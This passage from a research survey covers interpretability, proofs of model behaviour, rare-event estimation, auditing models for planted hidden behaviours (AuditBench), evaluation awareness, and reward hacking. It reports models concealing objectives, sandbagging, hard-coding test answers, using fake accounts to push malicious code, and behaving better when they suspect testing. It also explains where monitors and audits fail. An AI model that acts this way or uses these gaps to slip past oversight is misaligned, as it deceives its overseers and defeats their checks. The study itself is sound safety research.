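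Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of causally perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, up to about four functions, but still left far more than one explanation. The reduction suggests that networks with less spare capacity allow fewer explanations.

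Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists can describe a neuron as firing or as opening and closing its ion channels, and neither description is more real. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention. That is reasonable when two accounts describe the same process at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues found accounts at the same level that disagree about what the network computes. The disagreement cannot affect the answers for XOR, which has only four possible inputs. A language model has far more inputs than anyone can test, so two explanations that agree on the tested ones may make different predictions about the rest.

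Evidence from larger models makes the multiplicity look less serious. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was again to continue a repeated sequence. They built the sequences from four sets of words grouped by frequency in the training text, plus a mixed control set, and extracted three circuits per set from each model.

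Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the ones for rare words were larger. These differences in the diagrams are not enough to show that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism, because the connections specific to one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and internal representations could be swapped between bands. Even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits. The procedure can detect real differences, though. When the same team trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, the procedure correctly told the rules apart.

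The discovery algorithm therefore seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections, and two sets it picks may differ yet perform the same computation. The Pythia study does not refute Méloux and colleagues, since it did not look for rival algorithms inside a circuit. It also did not examine individual features or token positions, where specialisation might still exist. Interchangeable circuits are a problem for a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, because disabling one route may leave others that do the same job.

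Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of checking circuits overstates their accuracy. The check keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections rejected by the algorithm that selected the circuit. Keeping these extra connections raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a check that kept only the selected ones.

### From a replacement model back to the original

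An explanation is hardest to turn into a guarantee when the claim is that something is absent. Researchers often search a replacement model, such as one built from transcoders, because its features are easier to read. Suppose they find no deception circuit in it. To conclude that the original model has none, they would have to know that the search covered everything relevant in the replacement (the coverage problem) and that the replacement works the same way as the original (what Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem).

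Agreement between the outputs does not settle the second point. A replacement that matched the original on 99.9% of prompts would still differ on 1,000 in every million, and a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a million could occur only among those 1,000. Even a perfect match on all tested prompts would be weak evidence about untested ones if the two models compute their answers differently.

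Barez and colleagues suggest training replacements to respond to internal interventions as the original does. They also suggest looking for a theorem that limits how much the two computations can differ at a given reconstruction error. Without such a limit, researchers can report only that they did not find the mechanism in the replacement, which the survey describes as far from a useful guarantee.

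### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to use an explanation without having to trust it. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the output.

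The proof has two parts. One is a program *C* that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every model *M* of this architecture,

*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*

Running *C* on the trained weights then gives a proved lower bound on that model's accuracy. The explanation only guides the design of *C*, by showing which simplifications will weaken the bound only slightly. For everything the explanation leaves out, *C* uses the values that would hurt accuracy most. A poor explanation therefore makes the bound weak but never false. The explanation also need not be unique, since two rival explanations could each yield a valid bound.

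The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and returns the exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of how the model works. A program that uses the structure of a one-layer attention model takes less computation. To prove that the model is right on the sequence 5, 12, 40, 7, it only has to check sequences with the same maximum and the same last number that contain at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 40, 7 and 12, 12, 40, 7. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is. Programs that use the full explanation take even less computation, for instance by treating all sufficiently small numbers together because the attention head gives them little weight.

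| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The full explanation, with approximations of both the attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

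The first reduction in computation is enormous and loses less than five percentage points. The next, by a factor of about 16, loses 25 points. Much of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a model contributes +10 when a certain number is in last place and 0 otherwise, while another part contributes −10 and 0 in the same two cases. Their sum is always 0, but a program that saves time by minimising each part separately gets 0 + (−10) = −10. The correction in the table reduces this kind of error by moving the shared component into one of the two parts before minimising.

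Among proofs of similar length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations produced by any method. A flawed explanation is less likely to get a good grade this way than to have a readable label or a good reconstruction, because its errors and omissions loosen the bound.

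The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is noise without structure. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the three matrices that determine attention, the individual errors were small and largely cancelled in practice. Because nobody could explain why they cancelled, the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. This made its error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error and the accuracy bound worthless. All of this happened within a single layer, and in a deep network such errors can build up across many layers.

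Other researchers have since taken up the method, but it is still very far from working on a language model. The original transformers lacked the MLP blocks that language models use between attention layers, and the shortcut through simpler sequences works only with one layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a proof whose number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size would have to check about 10¹⁴ cases. The property is also easier than most safety properties, because "outputs the largest number" has an exact definition, unlike "does not deceive the user". Even a proved accuracy of 95% allows failure on one input in twenty.

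### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to get around the noise may be to estimate what typically happens instead of proving worst-case bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, mainly works on this approach. It aims to estimate how often a model does something catastrophic by analysing the model's weights, when such events are too rare to measure by sampling. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, a sample that contains no events cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

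ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

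Averaging 1/ε² random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm reach at least this accuracy in about the same time by deduction from the network's structure. No person would need to understand the explanation. ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

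So far ARC has shown this for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* considers simple layered networks with random weights and random inputs. Without running the network, the algorithm approximates the activations in each layer as a bell curve, tracks the most important departures from that shape, and works out how the next layer transforms them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as *N* samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%.

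The algorithm now ignores some departures from the bell curve that can become much more important in a trained network. ARC hopes to give the algorithm advice, updated at every step of training, about which ones to track. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind these results, says that analyzing trained networks or networks chosen by an adversary will probably require access to the process that produced them. Cryptographic results support this view by showing that a network's builder can plant some flaws that no efficient inspection of the network will find.

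Work on actual language models has used less ambitious methods. One earlier estimator transforms a model's activations so that they are uncorrelated, then treats them as if they were also independent, which is a stronger condition. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this mostly leads it to overestimate the probability of rare events. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but nothing guarantees that the error will go in that direction. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps with a one in ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion.

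None of these methods gives a guarantee, meaning a proved bound. Their accuracy is known only as an average over random networks or from test cases, so an estimate for a particular model could be badly wrong without any sign of it. They might still reveal a danger that no test had triggered, which sampling cannot do. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, who returned to the role in 2026, considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than an even chance that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and sees a significant probability that, if the approach is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

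## Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Compact proofs and estimates from the weights do not yet work on the language models that companies release. Researchers can still measure how well inspection works on a full-sized model by training a hidden behaviour into it, giving the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is, and counting how often they identify it. The result is easier to relate to a release decision than a reconstruction score, because these auditors do nearly the same job as people who examine a new model before release.

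### The auditing game

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the designers did not want, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model identified the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four examined the same model, so the game tested only one flaw. Rerunning it with the same people would not have provided more data, because they already knew the answer. The auditors did worse in another game in 2025, where access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

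### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench is a larger version of the game, and researchers can repeat it because the auditor is an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations, while others appear only in certain settings. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

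The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the team trained them not to. Half were trained to imitate rewritten answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other half were also trained to avoid the original, revealing answers, and these models hid the behaviour better. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 models.

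The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had produced 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a separate model judged that any of the guesses described the planted behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Average success |
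|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three, without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling fixes the opening words of its reply. Each may get around training that taught the model what to hide when it responds as an assistant. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all on the target model and returns the results.

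Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations. These were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model answers. How much the tools helped depended on how the team had trained the target model. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points.

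Training affected the other tools too. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group, which had learned them from documents. A tool that makes a model continue documents may reproduce some of that training text. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a future model would resemble if it had a flaw that nobody trained into it deliberately, so the averages in the table should not be read as detection rates for such a model.

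### When a good tool does not help the auditor

Some tools produced good evidence when tested on their own but did not help the investigator agent much, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The gap arose partly because the agent left tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have chosen anyway.

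A tool can also mislead the investigator. Steering towards honesty often made the target confess to misconduct it was not engaged in, and the agent then spent its effort on false leads. When the agent received summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing tool, had already held with the target, it questioned the target about a third as often as the chat-only agent did, and overall success fell to 30.9%.

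Thinking of a hypothesis is much harder than recognising evidence that fits it, and the agent did not always reach the right hypothesis even when it had relevant evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the flaw, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

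In another case, the features did help. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of the model, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 when it used features about AI governance to guide its questions. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and the helper versions of prefilling and text completion raised it to 15. Inspecting the activations was useful here, but tools that needed no access to them did at least as well.

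The investigator is a weak point in this comparison because a more capable agent might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. The ranking of the tools could also change. Their results are good evidence of what this kind of auditor could do with these tools in early 2026, but weaker evidence of how much information the activations contain.

### What a clean audit is worth

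Suppose that before an audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. The audit finds such a flaw 60% of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a flaw. The audit catches 60 of them and misses 40. Of the 900 sound models, it wrongly flags 45 and clears 855. It therefore clears 895 models in all, of which 40 have a flaw:

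P(flaw | clean audit) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

A clean audit cuts the probability of a flaw by a little more than half. An alarm changes it much more, raising it from 10% to 57%, because 60 of the 105 models the audit flags have a flaw.

The 4.5% figure depends on the assumed 60% detection rate, and auditors can measure a detection rate only on flaws they already know are there. The next table replaces the 60% with detection rates from AuditBench and keeps the other two assumptions fixed.

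| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | Best tool, easiest group of models | 1.5% |
| 60% | The example above | 4.5% |
| 51.3% | All tools, easiest group | 5.4% |
| 35.5% | Ordinary chat, all models | 7.0% |
| 22.2% | All tools, hardest group | 8.3% |
| 5% | Same as the false-alarm rate | 10% |

In the last row, the audit flags flawed and sound models equally often, so its result is no evidence of whether a model is flawed. A developer who measured a 60% detection rate on planted flaws would report 4.5% in all of these cases, because a clean audit doesn't show that the real flaw is of a kind that is harder to detect.

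Planted flaws may well be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of what a model represents, whereas a flaw that develops throughout training could be more diffuse. Their benchmark also provides no false-alarm rate for the formula, because every target had a planted behaviour, the investigator's task was to find one, and it was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right.

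Repeating the audit helps only if its misses are partly due to chance. If each audit independently had a 60% chance of finding the flaw, three clean audits in a row would lower the probability that the flaw is present to about 0.8%. But if the tools always find six kinds of flaw out of ten and never find the other four, the second and third audits will miss whatever the first one missed. The AuditBench results fall between these two cases, with some behaviours found in nearly every run and others in almost none.

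For a clean audit to lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 0.1%, it would need a detection rate of about 99.1%. By the rule of three, showing that rate with 95% confidence would require detecting all of about 350 independent planted flaws, whereas AuditBench has 14 behaviours.

### Inspection before release

Developers publish their assessments of new models in system cards, which now include inspection of the model's internals. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, with case studies of overly aggressive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analysis of its activations indicated that the model was aware at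 the time that these actions were transgressive. A record of the actions alone would not distinguish knowing transgression from an honest mistake, and a developer would need a different remedy for each.

The main reason to look inside a model, however, is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working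 towards an answer.

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion makes a difference. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from the company's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored how strongly the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to something the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to indicate that the awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

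A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

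Inspectors can also look for the activation pattern associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and run the test again. On Mythos Preview, Anthropic detected signs of such recognition in roughly 29% of the main behavioural tests where the model's written reasoning did not mention it, and suppressing them made the model's behaviour somewhat worse. No purely behavioural test could have provided this evidence. However, a model might also represent its suspicion of being tested in some way that the inspectors have not found and so cannot suppress.

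During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. Until someone separates the two effects, the same results support either explanation.

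Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses audits to support its claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Three of the four supporting arguments concern experience with earlier models and with training processes. The fourth is the alignment assessment, which includes the audits. This is much like the Bayes calculation, with a prior based on how the model came about and an update from examining it. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which would mean a lower detection rate in the calculation than the company assumes. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity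 evaluations.

### Whether inspection can become a reliable check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The reasoning is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can output whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking the computation that produces the output would be much harder. Some supporters go further and hold that inspection is the only reliable route.

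Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to accept both versions of the argument but argued against them later that year. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks inspection cannot meet the standard the argument sets either. The tools leave errors, and superposition makes it hard to know what they have missed. Finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence, but failing to find one means little unless the inspectors know they have not overlooked it, and nobody knows whether that would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

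The Bayes example has the same asymmetry, since an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 12 while a clean result divides them by only about 2.4. The factor of 12 depends on false alarms being rare, which is doubtful for a suspicious feature alone. In the successful AuditBench cases, the agent used the feature as a lead and then questioned the target until the behaviour appeared. The reliability of the original clue mattered little after that confirmation, but a clean audit has no comparable second step.

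Nanda tentatively takes "highly reliable" to mean roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects neither inspection nor behavioural testing to reach that level for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. The pragmatic proposal is to judge interpretability by how much it adds to a set of imperfect safeguards, and to use simpler methods where they work better. Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise basic research on sparse autoencoders was an earlier step in this direction.

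Combining auditing methods helps to the extent that they fail on different models. If behavioural tests miss 40% of flaws and inspection misses 60%, the two together miss 24% when their failures are independent, but still 40% when inspection catches only flaws that the tests would catch anyway. AuditBench gives limited support for the idea that inspection catches flaws that behavioural tests miss. White-box tools found behaviours that chat had missed, but in the examples that the paper describes in detail, better prompting found them too.

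Nanda's first choice was monitoring the chain of thought rather than inspection, on the grounds that a model probably has to write down intermediate steps when a task is near the limit of its ability. Evidence from 2026 has weakened that argument. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The earlier models in the comparison could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes at most. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

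AISI had expected some of this in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. As written reasoning becomes less informative, inspection becomes more valuable by comparison, but no more accurate.

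One reply from researchers who still aim for full understanding is that if they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, including any mechanism for deception hidden in it. Nanda finds this plausible under a strict enough definition of "understand", but worries that current reconstructions carry extra information in the exact values of their features, and that many individually harmless rules could combine into something harmful. The more serious objection is practical, because existing explanations fall far short of 99.9%. In the same debate, another researcher estimated that the best ones account for between 20% and 50% of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

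Auditing experiments on test models may also understate the value of inspecting internals. Companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into polishing test models, so commercial models' outputs may reveal less, making their internals more useful by comparison. AuditBench's results so far do not support this, because white-box tools did worse, relative to chat, on the models trained more strongly against confession. But that training was brief and had a narrow target. The advantage of inspecting internals would also disappear if developers trained models against the inspection tools.

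Some defenders think that detection is only about half the purpose of studying a network's internals. They think this work will also teach researchers what words such as "goal" and "deception" refer to in a neural network, and that without this knowledge an auditor does not know what to look for. A success rate on planted flaws would not measure that kind of progress. Nanda also makes a large exception for the possibility that great numbers of capable AI systems working on interpretability might find methods that human researchers would not, and does not claim to be able to predict how reliable those methods would be.

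## Optimising an imperfect reward

Some of the flaws that audits look for come from the reward, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whether or not the designers wanted it. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses. The *true reward* is the score the designers would give if they could judge every outcome correctly, and nobody knows how to write it down. A guarantee based on the reward therefore needs an argument that raising the proxy also raises the true reward, or at least does not lower it much.

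### The training objective

Designers can write a reward by hand as a set rule. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a boat-racing game in which the reward was the game's own score, and the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Designers can also learn a reward from people. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt *x*, and developers fit a separate network, the reward model, so that its scores r̂ predict the choices:

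P(annotator prefers *y* to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(*x*, *y*) − r̂(*x*, *y′*)))

If *y* scores one point higher than *y′*, the formula predicts that annotators choose *y* 73% of the time. A third option is an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. Such a check can be exact and still accept output that doesn't do the intended task, as with the AuditBench model that hard-coded the expected test answers.

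For language models, the usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A *policy* gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The first term is the average proxy reward, over prompts from the training set and responses that the policy produces. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

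KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over prompts of Σ_*y* π(*y*|*x*) ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*))

The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. If the policy always gives one particular response that the reference model gives one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The penalty subtracts β from the reward for each unit of divergence. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), its main purpose is to limit the damage from reward errors by keeping the policy's responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

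This objective has an exact solution:

π*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_ref(*y*|*x*) × e^(r̂(*x*, *y*)/β)

With β = 0.1, scoring half a point higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. This factor is the same whether the score is high because the response is good or because of a mistake.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues asked when such mistakes could matter at all. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the expected totals of two rewards under a policy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

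*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

so that some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and nobody can make the true reward worse by improving the proxy.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth two points. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses at random, but hackable if it can. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the second scores higher on the true reward, by 1.5 to 0.6.

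By the theorem, a pair of rewards is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two directions differ, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other, and stochastic policies allow small steps in every direction. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not prevent hacking, since both sets still allow such steps.

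Finite sets of policies are an exception. If the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line, then for any true reward there is a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by gradually rotating the true reward towards a different reward and stopping when two policies first tie, before their order reverses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement, which did not exclude policies on a single line. Reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities almost continuously, so the exception is of little use for a language model unless something restricts training to a short list of candidate policies.

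Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should validate any policy trained on one before deploying it. They also call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however small, even over a policy that training would never reach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the definition classes every proxy as hackable except a rescaled true reward, and argue that a good definition should set a threshold for how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible change of policy, but leaves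 open guarantees for limited changes.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how much people can lose when a reward omits something they value. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of four quantities that people care about: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a true value of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises to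 20, when all four are at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the true value falls to 14.1, below where it started. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The theorem covers every fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute. Optimising such a proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or bad, which is typical when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources to produce. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring true value that low. The loss may be much smaller if the omitted attribute has a natural floor or does not compete for the same resources as the attributes in the proxy.

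### When selection picks errors

Omissions from a reward are systematic errors, but purely random errors in a proxy also cause problems, because optimisation selects for high scores and errors can produce them. How serious these problems are depends on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose each response has a true value *V* and an error *X*, both independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a program keeps the response with the highest sum *V* + *X* out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages about 3.24. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning sum averages 4.58. By symmetry, half of it is true value:

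expected true value of the winner ≈ 4.58 / 2 ≈ 2.3

Selecting by true value would give 3.24. Although the errors are as large as the differences in value, selecting by the imperfect reward still achieves about 70% of the possible gain. With a million responses, the true value of the selected response rises to about 3.4.

An error has a *heavy tail* if the probability of an error above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−*tx*), as it does for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score of 10 could be the sum of a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or it could come from a worthless response with an error of 10. If the error is normal, the even split is far more likely. With the t distribution, the worthless response is about 20,000 times as likely as the even split. For large scores, the expected true value is then roughly 4 divided by the score, which gives 0.2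 for a score of 20 and 0.04 for a score of 100. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected gain goes to zero as the required score rises.

The KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, raising the average score by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.5. With the t distribution, a policy can produce a response that scores above 1,000 one time in every 1,000 and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average by at least 1 with a divergence of only about 0.013. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in a million, the divergence falls to about 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues show that under heavy-tailed error, policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward can have almost no divergence from the reference model and no more true value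 than that model. They do not show that training will find these policies, and they consider other outcomes more likely when developers use a fixed penalty.

They also tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found only extremely improbable ones, and a policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a divergence of over 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward. In theory, if errors are light-tailed and independent and true values have no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

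The assumption that error is independent of true value is doubtful. In one example, the error averages zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre responses have noisy scores. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so stricter selection eventually stops raising the true value of the chosen response. Reward models may well behave like this if they score unusual responses less reliably.

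### What human behaviour leaves undetermined

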